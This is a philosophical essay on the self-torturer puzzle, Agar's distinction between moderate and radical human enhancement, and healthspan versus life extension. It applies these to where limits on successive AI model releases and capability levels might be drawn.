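In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy proposed a way to detect the hidden differences between settings. As Tenenbaum and Raffman report it, the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He might say "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% of the time at the next. No single trial would show the difference, but the record gives him reason to expect slightly more pain at the higher setting. Since the two ends of the dial get quite different descriptions, the frequencies must change somewhere in between.

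Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the man may care only about how he feels right now, and that what he would have said on other occasions is not part of that. This seems a weak reply to the averaging argument, which can be made without mentioning feelings. Each week the man could be asked what he would pay to be free of the current. He would answer nothing at setting 0 and at least $10 million at setting 1,000, so his answer must rise by at least $10,000 at some step. His defender could avoid this conclusion only by saying that he has no definite answer at most settings. That may be true, but if he cannot say what he would pay to be free of the pain, he is in no position to say that another $10,000 is worth more than the added pain.

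A better objection concerns one-time choices. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, who has mild chronic back pain. Trustworthy scientists offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and no further offers will follow. Surely he may accept. But if each step does a fixed amount of harm, whether or not other steps follow, then a step that is a mistake within the series is also a mistake by itself.

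The objection is weak for steps near the peak. A man who started at 312 and could take only one more step would lose just $16 overall by taking it, so it is unsurprising that taking it seems reasonable. At 799, the next step would do him $25,600 worth of harm in return for $10,000, and the averaging argument implies that he should refuse it even as a one-off. That sounds odd for a difference he cannot feel, but less odd if he has forty years to live, since the harm then averages about seven cents an hour and the payment less than three.

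The argument also allows for very uneven steps. Perhaps 999 of them do nothing and one does all the damage, as when a single extra load collapses a bridge. Someone who has no idea which step that is should still assign each an expected harm of H/1,000.

### Choosing a stopping point in advance

Quinn himself accepted the man's preferences as they were and looked for the answer in planning. The man should settle on a reasonable stopping point before he starts and then keep to it, unless he learns something that he had not allowed for. To choose the point, he should ignore neighbouring settings and compare ones far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. Erik Carlson turned this idea into a rule, which White adopts. If the man prefers 300 to every lower setting on the coarse list, but prefers some lower setting to 350, he should plan to stop at 300. (With the figures in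 the table, the rule also picks 300.)

The difficulty comes when he reaches 300 and notices that 301 pays $10,000 and feels the same. Michael Bratman answers that he should expect to regret going on, because if he drops this plan he has no reason to think he will keep to any other, and he will continue to the last setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman think this is too quick. Someone who plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26 has more money and feels no worse, and it is hard to call her irrational. They are right about her, but if her only reason for moving on was that the next setting felt the same, she had that reason at 26 as well. Since she stopped there, she must have had some other reason to stop, and it would have been just as good at 25.

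White's objection to plans is more damaging. Suppose a man never makes a plan, trusts himself to stop in time and ends up at 1,000. He has broken no plan, but he has plainly gone wrong, and in a worse way than by failing to plan. White concludes that the man should choose as if he had made a reasonable plan at the start, even if he didn't. He should refuse any step that it would have been foolish, at the start, to plan on taking. This corrects the mistake of judging each setting only against the one just below it, a "shifting baseline" that rises as he does. At every setting, he should ask whether all the money so far is worth all the pain so far, compared with stopping at each earlier setting.

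This assumes that the man can recognise a good stopping point from setting 0. Budolfson doubts it, since a few minutes at setting 300 give the man little idea of what living with that pain for decades would be like, or of what millions of dollars would do for him meanwhile. Budolfson advises continuing until the best point has clearly passed, then stopping. This is sensible when going slightly too far does little harm, as in the table, but dangerous when it does great harm.

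### Projects with no decisive moment

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that many ordinary projects have no decisive moment. An author can always read one more newspaper article without endangering her book, but she will never finish the book if she reads one every time she would rather read than write. They say this would make her irrational, even though none of her individual choices was. Her project requires her to write often enough, and it permits her to write on any particular afternoon even if reading would be better for her just then. Similarly, the self-torturer has the project of living a relatively pain-free life. It requires him to refuse the money before the pain becomes unacceptable, and it permits him to refuse at a given setting without proving that the next one would be worse.

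This account is useful to anyone who has to defend stopping. They are often challenged to show that the next step is harmful, and it implies that they don't have to. But it gives little guidance on when to stop. White describes a philosopher who learns that a nearby nuclear plant is leaking radiation and stays at his desk to work on an article he could easily finish at home. Typing serves his project, but that does not make staying reasonable, so a permission of this kind must have limits that Tenenbaum and Raffman do not supply.

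Other critics deny that the project is vague. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that an interest in avoiding pain is graded, so less pain is always better and no vague level counts as "enough". If that is right, each step does a small harm of its own and the averaging argument applies directly. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that their case fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer.

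Chrisoula Andreou (2023) argues in *Choosing Well* that someone who always treats trivial effects as trivial can gradually reach a terrible result, because "big stuff is made of small stuff." She accepts that it may be rational to prefer each setting to the one before. But people also sort outcomes into categories such as terrible, okay and good, and she thinks it irrational to finish in a lower category than one could have reached. The categories have vague borders, so no single step takes the man from good to okay. Her rule therefore applies to the series as a whole, and it sometimes requires him to turn down a step that he prefers.

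Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, replies that the categories may be unnecessary, because preferences alone can rule out the disastrous settings when applied to the whole series. Setting 300 beats setting 1,000 and everything that setting 1,000 beats, so there is no reason to end at 1,000. On both accounts, the official should do roughly the same thing, which is to check the total regularly and not only the latest change.

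### Risk, retreat and rivals

Much of this changes if the harm is a risk. Suppose each step has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster and otherwise does nothing. The chance that the disaster has happened is about 1% after 10 steps, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. Unlike pain, the danger does not build up, so someone who has avoided disaster for 500 steps faces the same odds at step 501 as at step 1. If a disaster would cost him $16 million, each step has an expected cost of $16,000, so even the first is not worth taking for $10,000. If it would cost $5 million, the expected cost is $5,000 and every step is worth taking.

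Tenenbaum and Raffman think that this "always or never" verdict discredits the standard theory, since it seems reasonable to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit. That is reasonable if the later cigarettes bring less pleasure or more danger. If they are exactly like the first, it is harder to see why anyone should smoke some and refuse the rest.

A hidden threshold is a different case because the danger grows with every safe step. Budolfson describes a game in which someone secretly draws a number from 1 to 1,000. The player gets $10,000 for each day before that number and loses $100 on the day he reaches it. He should play until he loses. But if reaching the number would cost him $5 million, he should stop after about 500 days, even though he has won every day.

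If the self-torturer could turn the dial back down, he could safely go too far and return, but this would help him only if he learned from the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap. After three swaps he has the computer he started with and $97 of his original $100.

Rivals make matters worse. Suppose ten people share one current, and each in turn may raise it by a step and collect $10,000. If the harms in the table are split equally among them, even the last step costs the person who takes it only $3,200, so every step is now in the interest of whoever takes it. Yet after 100 steps each, every person has received $1 million and suffered about $1.6 million worth of harm. A private resolution to stop is little use, because the person who stops still suffers from what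 the others do. Kagan (2011) discusses many-person cases in which no single act seems to make any difference. Driving a car that burns a lot of fuel for fun is a familiar example.

Ending the rivalry would not be enough, though. Andreou argued in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005) that even a perfectly unified group could ruin its environment by following its own understandable preferences.

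### A sequence of model releases

A series of AI models resembles the dial in that no single release seems decisive. A company that compares each new model only with the last one has the self-torturer's shifting baseline. It should instead ask White's question of whether all the benefits since some fixed earlier date are worth all the added risk since then. Anyone who believes that the series will end in disaster must also believe that at least one release adds to the danger. But this argument gives no reason to expect disaster. The self-torturer can try setting 1,000 to find out how bad it is, whereas people disagree about where AI development leads.

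The comparison also fails because the self-torturer is offered the same bargain on the same device at every step. Between releases, AI developers learn how people use and misuse their models, and they can add safeguards that make earlier models safer too. A stopping point chosen years ahead could therefore turn out much too low or much too high, and on both Quinn's view and White's, a plan no longer binds once circumstances have changed in ways nobody could have foreseen.

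But everyone expects the next model to be stronger and the next safeguards to be somewhat better, so a company can plan for both, for example by ruling out models above a certain level of ability until a named safeguard has passed a named test. Proposals for successive limits on AI are plans of this kind, and they need several companies to agree because one company's restraint does not bind its rivals. The case for planning ahead is strongest when a release is hard to reverse. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, the company cannot withdraw it as it could a model that runs only on its own computers.

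## How do ethicists separate moderate from radical human enhancement?

A plan to stop AI development at some level of ability needs a reason for choosing that level. Ethicists have looked for the same kind of reason in the debate over human enhancement, the use of technology, usually biotechnology, to raise people's abilities. An older proposal draws the line at normal health. The philosopher Nicholas Agar draws it much higher, close to the limit of what people can now do. His critics reply that this limit would move as soon as people began to enhance themselves.

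### The line at normal health

Health services have a practical reason to separate treatment from enhancement because they must decide what to pay for. One common approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) calls the normal function account, counts people as healthy if they can do what others of their age and sex typically can. Treatment restores patients to that level, and anything that takes them past it is enhancement. Critics ask whether this account would require engineers to limit a powered wheelchair's range to the distance a person can walk before tiring.

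The word "normal" is also ambiguous. It can mean normal for the patient or normal for the population, and Mukerji and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Towards a Moderate Stance on Human Enhancement*, find a problem with each meaning. If it means normal for the patient, a drug that helps someone born with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder is an enhancement, because she never concentrated any better without it. If it means normal for the population, somebody has to choose how far below average a person must be before help counts as treatment. The usual definition of intellectual disability sets the limit at an IQ of 70, so the same drug would be a treatment for a patient who scores 69 and an enhancement for one who scores 71. Mukerji and Nida-Rümelin conclude that a sharp distinction is unwarranted and that people should judge each technology on its merits.

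The objection about 69 and 71 shows only that the line at 70 is stipulated, and a health service can use a stipulated line. The objection about inborn conditions is more serious, because the choice of baseline changes the verdict on a clear case.

Treating injured champions raises the boundary between health care and enhancement. Suppose an injury leaves an Olympic runner no faster than average. Most people would say she has a claim to treatment, although she is still within the normal range. But if doctors should restore her to a champion's level, it is hard to explain why bringing other people up to that level is not also health care. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, only interventions that create abilities no human being has had before would then count as enhancement.

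Agar draws nearly the same line, but he starts by asking whether more ability would be good for the person who gets it, whereas a health service asks what doctors owe their patients.

### What Agar means by "radical"

Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, recounts that Agar's 2004 book defended technologies that would let parents enhance their future children, provided that the enhancements enriched the children's life plans and did not constrain them. Agar's 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement* endorses moderate enhancement, which improves significant abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", but rejects radical enhancement, which improves them to levels that "greatly exceed" what is currently possible.

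Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, quotes these definitions and adds examples from Agar's earlier book, *Humanity's End*, where radical enhancement means dramatically exceeding Albert Einstein's intellect, the sprinter Usain Bolt's speed or the longevity of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Someone who used genetic modification to match today's elite athletes would be only moderately enhanced.

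The definitions measure the level a person reaches, regardless of how much she has changed. If an office worker who runs 100 metres in 16 seconds acquired Bolt's speed, she would change greatly, but her enhancement would be moderate because human beings can already run that fast. Bolt might count as radically enhanced after a smaller gain. This fits awkwardly with Agar's reasons for caution, several of which concern how the change affects the person who undergoes it.

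The border between moderate and radical enhancement is also vague. Blackford suggests that people could disagree about whether a sprinter who used a drug to run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds (Bolt's record is 9.58) was radically enhanced, but not about one who ran as fast as a cheetah. Agar's arguments concern clear cases like the second, so the unclear cases don't undermine them, just as unclear cases of a heap don't show that there are no heaps. He does need to explain why ability should stop being worth having somewhere beyond the human range.

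### Two ways to value an ability

For this he borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) explains it with MacIntyre's example of chess. A good player may win prize money, which is an external good because, although playing produced it, she could have got it in some other way. The experience of planning an attack or reasoning through an endgame is an internal good, because nobody can have it without playing chess.

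Agar describes an objective ideal, which he attributes to transhumanists such as Ray Kurzweil and Max More, on which an ability's value to its owner rises with its measured amount. A second extra 400 years of life may add less than the first, but a further gain never makes things worse. On the anthropocentric ideal, people judge gains by human standards and count internal goods as well as external ones, so further gains can eventually make a life worse. The philosopher John Danaher gives the example that an extra 100 IQ points would make a life go better but an extra 500 would make it go worse. Agar thinks both ideals are legitimate ways of measuring, and he does not claim that this reversal happens for every ability.

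Danaher doubts that the two ideals are so clearly distinct, because someone who thinks that more is always better can count internal goods too. A stronger chess player, for example, may enjoy deeper plans. So counting internal goods does not by itself imply the downturn, and Agar has to show that people would lose more of these goods than they gained.

### What the enhanced person could lose

Agar's first argument, as Danaher (2014) summarises it in *Should we bet on radical enhancement?*, is that ordinary people are rightly uninterested in the feats of the radically enhanced because they cannot accurately imagine what performing them is like. Agar calls such accurate imagining veridical engagement. A spectator who has run for a bus has some idea of what the last mile of a marathon is like, but she has no idea what it would be like to run the whole distance in twenty minutes, and she might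 watch it much as she would watch a motorcycle.

Agar also expects that the enhanced person would stop caring about her earlier life. *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (Agar, 2014) gives the examples of love for a spouse and a lifelong passion for Jane Austen. People care about Austen's fiction because of what they learn from it about human beings, and a far more intelligent reader might see no value in it. The enhanced person might be delighted with the change, but Agar gives her delight no weight because the change itself produced it. *Truly Human Enhancement* compares this to *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a film in which aliens replace people with emotionless copies who insist they are better off. Agar thinks people should decide whether to be enhanced by the values they hold beforehand.

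Blackford replies that many ordinary choices change a person's values. People have children or join the army knowing that they will come to care about different things, and many welcome the change. He argues that radical enhancement is unusual because nobody has been through it and can advise others, as fathers can advise an expectant father. This is a good reason for caution, but it would weaken as people gained experience, and it does not single out any level of ability.

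How much a person would lose through enhancement probably depends on how large the enhancement is. Someone whose IQ rose by 5 points would almost certainly still love her husband and her favourite novels, but someone who became a hundred times as intelligent might love neither. New pleasures might not make up for that loss. In the Bible, Job loses his children and his wealth, and later receives other children and twice the wealth, but the new children do not undo the loss of the first ones. If the comparison holds, the pleasures of a radically enhanced life would not console someone who cared about the life she had.

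Harms that grow faster than benefits are enough to make the curve turn down. Suppose that each extra IQ point brings 10 units of benefit, while the harm from lost attachments grows with the square of the gain and is 1 unit for a gain of 5 points. A gain of 100 points brings 1,000 units of benefit and 400 of harm. The person does best with a gain of 125, and beyond 250 she is worse off than with no gain at all. These figures are invented, and different ones would put the best gain at 20 points or 900. The argument gives no reason to place the peak at the edge of the human range. As with the self-torturer's dial, stopping slightly early or late would make little difference to her, so somebody would still have to stipulate the line.

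### Pyramids, steak and moral uncertainty

An advocate of radical enhancement might accept all of this but appeal to external goods, arguing that if radically enhanced scientists could cure cancer, it would be perverse to refuse the cure so that we can keep enjoying Jane Austen. Agar answers that machines can help find the cure without changing anybody. He imagines a pharaoh who can invest either in drugs and robotic limbs for his workers or in machines that cut and haul the stone. The machines are the better investment, partly because engineers do not have to connect them to a living body.

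In a 2016 conference draft on Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher reads this as an argument from moral uncertainty. The standard example is a diner who thinks eating steak is probably permissible but might be gravely wrong. She has reason to order the chickpea curry, which is not wrong in either case and is only slightly less enjoyable. Similarly, nobody knows whether a radically enhanced life would contain new internal goods that made up for the lost ones. If it would not, enhancement is a disaster. Even if it would, people would have given up goods they knew for goods they did not need, since machines would have supplied the external ones anyway. Either way, people do better to stay roughly as they are.

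The argument assumes that the good outcome is not very good. An enthusiast who expects the new art and music to be vastly better than ours could rationally accept some risk to get them.

Danaher himself rejects the argument because machines destroy internal goods too. A surgeon replaced by a robot loses the chance to use her skill as well as her salary. He adds that people might need radical enhancement to keep up with the machines, and so to keep the activities that Agar wants to protect. Both choices therefore carry moral risk, unlike the choice between the steak and the curry. Danaher's draft defines radical enhancement more loosely than Agar does, as anything beyond the normal human range, but the objection works just as well against Agar's definition.

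### The reversal test

In 2006 Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for bias towards the status quo. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence. The test is to ask her whether lowering it would also be bad. If she says yes, she must think the present level is about the best there could be, and she ought to explain why. Evolution does not select for good lives, so it would be a strange coincidence if it had happened to produce the best level. If she has no explanation, it is reasonable to suspect that she prefers the present level just because she is used to it.

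Agar easily passes the test when it is applied to current human abilities, since he thinks a modest rise would be good. But the test can also be applied to the level he prefers, and he must then explain why the best level for us should lie just above the human maximum. His answer is that human beings wrote the novels and invented the games, so it is no coincidence that these goods suit human abilities. People also build their sense of who they are around the things they value. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* explains that the philosopher G. A. Cohen gave this as a reason for wanting to keep those things.

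I think this answers the charge of bias, but it would justify too much. Agar accepts that being a chimpanzee is not objectively inferior, and neither is being posthuman, that is, far beyond human limits. He claims only that his own values make either one wrong for him. A thoughtful chimpanzee could give the same reason for remaining a chimpanzee, and people several steps beyond us could give it for remaining where they were.

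In Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test, a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence. Scientists prevent the loss with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, and people will become cleverer than they ever were unless they deliberately undo the treatment. Few of us would want them to damage their brains to return to the old level, which suggests that it was never ideal. Agar could accept this for a small rise but argue that a very large one would bring the same losses however it came about.

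### A chain of moderate steps

Brennan (2023) argues in *Weak transhumanism* that Agar's permission for moderate enhancement undermines his ban on radical enhancement. Once a society has lived with a moderate enhancement for a while, the improved abilities become the norm. The next generation is then permitted to make another moderate improvement, as is each generation after it, until their descendants have abilities that we would call radically enhanced.

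Usain Bolt's 100-metre record averages 10.44 metres per second. Suppose each generation adds 0.2 metres per second to the highest speed anyone can reach, and everyone agrees a gain of this size is moderate.

| Generation | Highest speed (metres per second) | Time for 100 metres (seconds) | Gain over the previous generation | Gain over Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.44 | 9.58 | – | – |
| 1 | 10.64 | 9.40 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
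| 2 | 10.84 | 9.23 | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 12.44 | 8.04 | 1.6% | 19% |
| 50 | 20.44 | 4.89 | 1.0% | 96% |
| 100 | 30.44 | 3.29 | 0.7% | 192% |

The second generation already includes something like Blackford's doubtful runner, and the hundredth keeps pace with a cheetah. Yet each generation's champion is less than 2% faster than the last one's, and the percentage shrinks over the series.

The answer depends on what "currently" refers to in Agar's definition. If it refers to a fixed date, such as 2014, the runners become radically enhanced at some point after the first few steps. If it refers to the time of each decision, the next step is always close to what is currently possible, so no step is ever radical. On this second reading the standard moves with the cases, whereas in an ordinary sorites argument it stays fixed. The experts who compared each new forged Vermeer with the earlier forgeries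 also used a moving standard.

Brennan accepts Agar's account of what people could lose and claims only that gradual steps avoid the losses. He requires each enhancement to be moderate compared with the recipient's own baseline, which doctors should measure no earlier than the age of two. Some of the accumulated enhancements must therefore come before birth or in infancy, when a child has no settled values to lose. (Adults on average remember nothing from before their third birthday.) A generation must stop if only a radical step is available.

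Brennan understates how much the argument depends on the restriction about age. If enhancement before the age of two cannot make a person lose her values, the first generation could give its children all hundred steps at once without harming them in the way Agar fears. The slow series would then be needed mainly for everyone else, beginning with the parents.

### Replies open to Agar

Danaher raised a related objection to Agar, asking why someone could not change so gradually that each stage kept a strong link with the one before. Agar replied that sudden dementia would be terrifying, but people should want to prevent dementia even when it comes on slowly. That is a good answer about a single life, because the patient loses things she used to have. It does not work against Brennan's series, in which the people at the end never had what the people at the beginning would have lost.

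Agar also thinks that human parents may reasonably not want children who will see them as "contemptibly primitive", though he grants that a child born into a society of posthumans has nothing to regret. This is a strong objection to taking all hundred steps at once, but a weak one to taking a single step, since many parents already have children who are slightly cleverer than they are.

His best reply is to judge the whole series by the values that people hold now, much as the self-torturer should weigh all of the money against all of the pain. Brennan considers this objection and calls it humanity's loss. No individual in the series suffers, but our distant descendants might take the sort of interest in our art and science that we take in the remains of *Homo erectus*. Brennan concedes the loss but says that progress requires it, and adds that any generation may stop if things are getting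 worse. That safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because each generation would judge by standards that the earlier steps had helped to form and might not notice what had been lost.

But it is not obvious why our standards should bind people who live a thousand years from now. Blackford observes that if our ancestors had foreseen the modern world, they might have prevented changes that we are glad of, such as the decline of many sexual taboos. Today's human limits also partly result from earlier enhancements. Brennan counts education and diet as enhancements that have already become part of the norm.

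One of Brennan's signs of radical enhancement, that the enhanced and the unenhanced can no longer relate to one another, is close to Agar's own concern. This is the most promising candidate for a difference in kind, since it would change how the two groups live together and what they could share. But neighbouring generations in the series would always understand each other, and only distant ones would not. Agar therefore has a reason to be wary of generation 100, but no reason to stop at generation 8 rather than generation 12.

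### What carries over to AI

Agar's main argument is about the good of the person enhanced, so it mostly doesn't apply to improving machines. Training a stronger AI model does not in itself make anyone lose a love of Jane Austen, and nobody thinks a crane crosses a moral boundary by lifting far more than any human can. Some people think that AI systems may have interests of their own, but the usual case for limiting them rests on what they could do to others. Taken literally, Agar's argument even favours powerful machines, because the pharaoh's best choice is to leave his workers as they are and build something stronger.

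Agar's worries about bystanders do carry over. He expects ordinary scientists would find it deeply unsatisfying to accept radically enhanced colleagues' results with no hope of understanding them. He also fears that beings with far superior abilities might claim a higher moral status than persons, and then treat persons as we now treat animals. Brennan's answer was to enhance nearly everyone together, with a long pause after each step, so that the people left behind would be a minority who refused, as the Amish refuse much modern technology.

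With AI, everyone is in the position of that minority, because the machines improve while human abilities stay much the same. The steps also come months apart, so the same adults live through many of them. Brennan relies on the pauses between steps to give people time to notice trouble and withdraw. He sets aside the fear of an intelligence explosion partly because he thinks it applies better to AI than to human enhancement.

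The problem of a moving baseline also applies to AI. A rule that lets AI exceed human ability by a fixed margin is ambiguous in the same way as Agar's "currently possible", and some proposals would openly let the limit rise as human capabilities grow. If people become more capable by using AI, each new system could raise the limit for the next one. Whoever writes such a rule has to specify whose abilities set the baseline, with what tools, and in what year.

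## What does the comparison with healthspan show, and where does it fail?

Human lifespan is a more familiar example of small increases that add up to something strange. Suppose doctors learned to add healthy years one at a time. Nearly everyone would welcome the first few, many people would hesitate over 500, and nobody could name the year at which the extra time stops being clearly good. AI can seem similar. People like a slightly better assistant and are uneasy about a machine far more capable than any human, but no single model marks the point where they become uneasy.

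Nobody seems to have published the healthspan comparison as an argument about AI. In the nearest published comparison, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The paper asks whether the gamble is worth taking, but not where a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind. The healthspan comparison is still worth testing, partly because researchers on ageing have argued for years over whether anyone can pursue the modest goal without the ambitious one.

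### Healthspan under a fixed ceiling

Lifespan is the whole length of a life, and healthspan is the part free of serious disease. The modest goal owes much to James Fries, a rheumatologist at Stanford University. In *Aging, Natural Death, and the Compression of Morbidity*, Fries (1980) observed that the average length of life had risen from 47 to 73 years since the start of the century, while the maximum had not increased. As fewer people die young, deaths cluster just below that maximum. He calculated that the average could rise to about 85 and not much further.

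Fries hoped that illness would follow the same pattern. If chronic illness starts later and death does not, the period of illness shrinks. He called this the compression of morbidity (illness). Nearly a decade later, in *The Compression of Morbidity*, he described the ideal as a vigorous life that ends in a swift and painless decline. He liked to compare it to the carriage in a poem by Oliver Wendell Holmes, which ran well until it fell to pieces all at once.

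Compression is only one possible effect of a treatment. *Against “Extending Healthspan but Not Lifespan” as a Goal for Biogerontology*, an October 2025 preprint, describes several others, shown here with illustrative round numbers.

| What the treatment does | Healthy years | Ill years | Lifespan | Share of life spent ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 10 | 80 | 12.5% |
| Delays illness but not death (Fries's hope) | 78 | 2 | 80 | 2.5% |
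| Delays illness and death equally | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Halves the speed of ageing | 140 | 20 | 160 | 12.5% |
| Delays death but not illness | 70 | 20 | 90 | 22% |

Extending healthspan therefore differs from extending life in more than degree. Halving the speed of ageing adds 70 healthy years and also doubles the years of illness.

So far, the world as a whole has not followed the pattern in Fries's row. Fight Aging!'s *The Mission is to Obtain More Years of Life* quotes an article citing World Health Organization data that show life expectancy rising faster than healthy life expectancy between 2000 and 2019. The article puts the average gap between the two at about 9.6 years. The Medical Independent (2024) concluded that Fries's predictions were inaccurate. It also reported that a stroke left him profoundly incapacitated for the last four years of his life, though one man's case is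 not evidence about populations.

### Weak and strong life extension

Writers on ageing usually distinguish weak, or moderate, life extension from strong, or radical, life extension, a division that resembles Agar's two levels of enhancement. García-Barranquero (2022), in *Beyond the weak and strong life extension division*, quotes the two main versions. For Harry Moody (2001), weak life extension raises average life expectancy from 76 to 100, shortens the period of illness and leaves the maximum lifespan at about 120. Strong life extension raises the average to 200 and the maximum to about 240. Jayne Lucke and Wayne Hall (2006) set a much lower threshold for strong life extension, with most people reaching 112 and some reaching 140.

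A society whose oldest members are 140 has strong life extension according to Lucke and Hall, but falls between Moody's two categories. All of them measured in years, and even a scale that good did not determine where to draw the line.

Many writers put the line at the longest verified human life. Jeanne Calment lived for 122 years and 164 days and still holds that record, according to NDTV's *Humans Could Live For 1,400 Years*. García-Barranquero objects that the longest life on record is not the same as the longest biologically possible, which nobody knows. Calment probably died of some chance event, such as an infection, and could have lived longer. Someone who outlived her by a day would move the line even if medicine had not changed. Xiao Dong and colleagues argued in 2016 that ages at death among the very oldest had levelled off at about 115. Other researchers looked at the longest-lived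 people in France, Japan and the United States for each year since 1968 and found no sign that the rise had to stop.

If biology sets a ceiling on human lifespan, there is a principled cutoff between weak and strong life extension, because doctors can help more people reach the ceiling but would have to change ageing itself to take anyone past it. If there is no ceiling, Calment's age is a cutoff chosen by convention, and it moves when someone outlives her.

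García-Barranquero concludes that it makes no sense to classify life extension by number of years. This goes too far, since a life of 500 years is strong life extension on every version of the distinction, even if cases near 130 are unclear. He makes a better point with an imagined "Peter Pan drug" that halts ageing for as long as someone takes it. A woman who stops taking it at 80 and then ages normally for 40 years dies at 120, younger than Calment, so her life extension counts as weak. But her life would differ from ours far more than the life of someone who survived in frail health until 123.

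### Can research stop at healthspan?

In 2018 Jay Olshansky, a prominent longevity researcher, wrote that medicine for people over 65 should measure its success by healthspan and no longer make life extension its main goal. This position is attractive because it offers what nearly everyone wants and postpones the question of living 500 years.

The October 2025 preprint replies that this is a sensible goal for geriatricians, whose patients will die of ageing regardless of treatment, but not for biologists who hope to slow ageing. In rodents, the diets, drugs and mutations that slow ageing often extend both healthspan and lifespan. Most old people also die of the diseases of old age, so a treatment that postpones the disease will often postpone the death. From the late 1960s to about 2000, deaths from cardiovascular disease fell steeply among older Americans. Some people who would have died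 quickly of a heart attack probably lived to die slowly of cancer or Alzheimer's disease instead, but no doctor would withhold heart treatment for that reason.

The preprint's claim is more careful than it first appears. It says that treatments for ageing will always reduce disease and "may" extend life, and that whether they compress illness into a shorter period is largely a matter of chance. It also reports little sign that anything will soon lengthen human lives as much as some treatments lengthen the lives of mice.

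In 2026 Han and de Magalhães made a stronger claim in *The ethics case for longevity science*. They regard treating ageing as preventive medicine, like vaccination, and think it inconsistent to prevent every disease of old age while leaving alone the process that causes them. Their paper probably should not count as independent of the preprint, which acknowledges grants to a "J.P.M." from the same two funders that support João Pedro de Magalhães. He is also chief scientific officer of a company working on rejuvenation. The papers do not quite agree, since Han and de Magalhães reassure readers that the field aims to compress illness, while according to the preprint nobody can promise that.

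Han and de Magalhães are right that the idea of prevention has no built-in stopping point, since preventing a heart attack at 470 is as much prevention as preventing one at 70. But this only rules out a line drawn inside medicine. Someone who accepts a treatment that adds five years has not agreed to the next hundred such treatments, and might have other reasons to refuse them, such as worries about crowding or about rulers who never die. Han and de Magalhães answer that term limits and elections are better remedies for entrenched power than death is. That seems right, though people who expect to rule for 300 years might find ways around a term limit.

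### The Makropulos argument

Bernard Williams's "The Makropulos Case" (1973) gives the best-known argument that a very long life would be a different kind of life. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek, in which a sixteenth-century court physician tries out an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. When the play takes place, she is 337 and has lost interest in everything, and she refuses another dose and dies.

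Williams distinguished two sorts of desire. Conditional desires, such as those for food or pain relief, matter only to someone who will go on living anyway. Categorical desires, such as wanting to write a novel or see one's children flourish, give a person a reason to go on living. Williams thought that someone with a settled character can have only so many categorical desires and will eventually run out. She could escape by becoming a person with different ones, but then it is doubtful that she has survived. Pollen's *Who Wants to Live Forever?* describes a stamp collector who has three centuries to find every stamp he wants. The search becomes almost easy, and he stops enjoying it.

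If Williams is right, someone who lives long enough loses her reason to go on. That would be a difference in kind, but a superficial one in Adler's sense, because only additional years produced it. In an essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, John Danaher explains the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's objection that a limited supply of categorical desires must run out after some finite time, so Williams's argument is about very long lives and not specifically about immortal ones. But the argument does not fix that time, which could be 337 years or 337,000.

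In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) reply that 300 years seem far too few. They argue that some pleasures are repeatable, quoting Corliss Lamont, who still loved water after drinking it for sixty-two years. They see no reason why projects directed at the world should run out, since new diseases appear and people write new novels. They suspect that Williams pictured a person's possible projects as a library with a large but fixed number of books. They also quote Connie Rosati, who thinks that whether a long life goes stale depends on the person's character and circumstances.

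This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would necessarily become bored. Many people still might, and some of the examples are weaker than they seem, because a very capable AI might cure diseases and understand the physics of the universe before people do. But even if Williams is right about most people, they would lose interest at different ages. Each would have a reason to stop at some point, as Elina did, but a legislature would have no reason to choose one age for all of them.

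### From longer lives to stronger machines

Williams's argument has no obvious counterpart for AI, since a model's growing abilities do not exhaust anybody's reasons to live the way extra centuries of life might. The dispute between Olshansky and his critics does have a counterpart. Fries wanted to bring everyone closer to a ceiling that a few people had already reached. The matching aim for AI would be to give everyone help as good as the best doctors, lawyers and programmers can offer now, without going beyond what humans can do.

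The comparison seems to me most useful for showing that a modest purpose does not guarantee a modest result. Biologists cannot promise a treatment that postpones disease without affecting lifespan, because ageing affects both. AI developers may be in a similar position. If a grader rewards programs that run faster, training keeps improving the model even after its programs run faster than anything the best human programmer could write. A developer who wants the model to stay below the best human level therefore has to choose to stop there.

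The comparison fits less well in other respects, because health has a reference state and capability has none. A patient is well when the disease has gone, and Fries's programme would be complete if nobody spent any years ill. The edges of health are disputed, and *AI as IA* (2025), which discusses the use of AI to augment human thinking, accepts a mixed category of "therapeutic enhancements". Still, everyone agrees that a person with a broken leg is less than healthy, whereas no amount of skill at mathematics would make a model "well". Researchers who want a scale of capability have to choose both ends themselves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) sets current capability at 0 and the effective limit of the present research approach at 1, with artificial general intelligence halfway between them. It adds that these values do not mean that today's AI has no ability or that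 1 is a fundamental limit.

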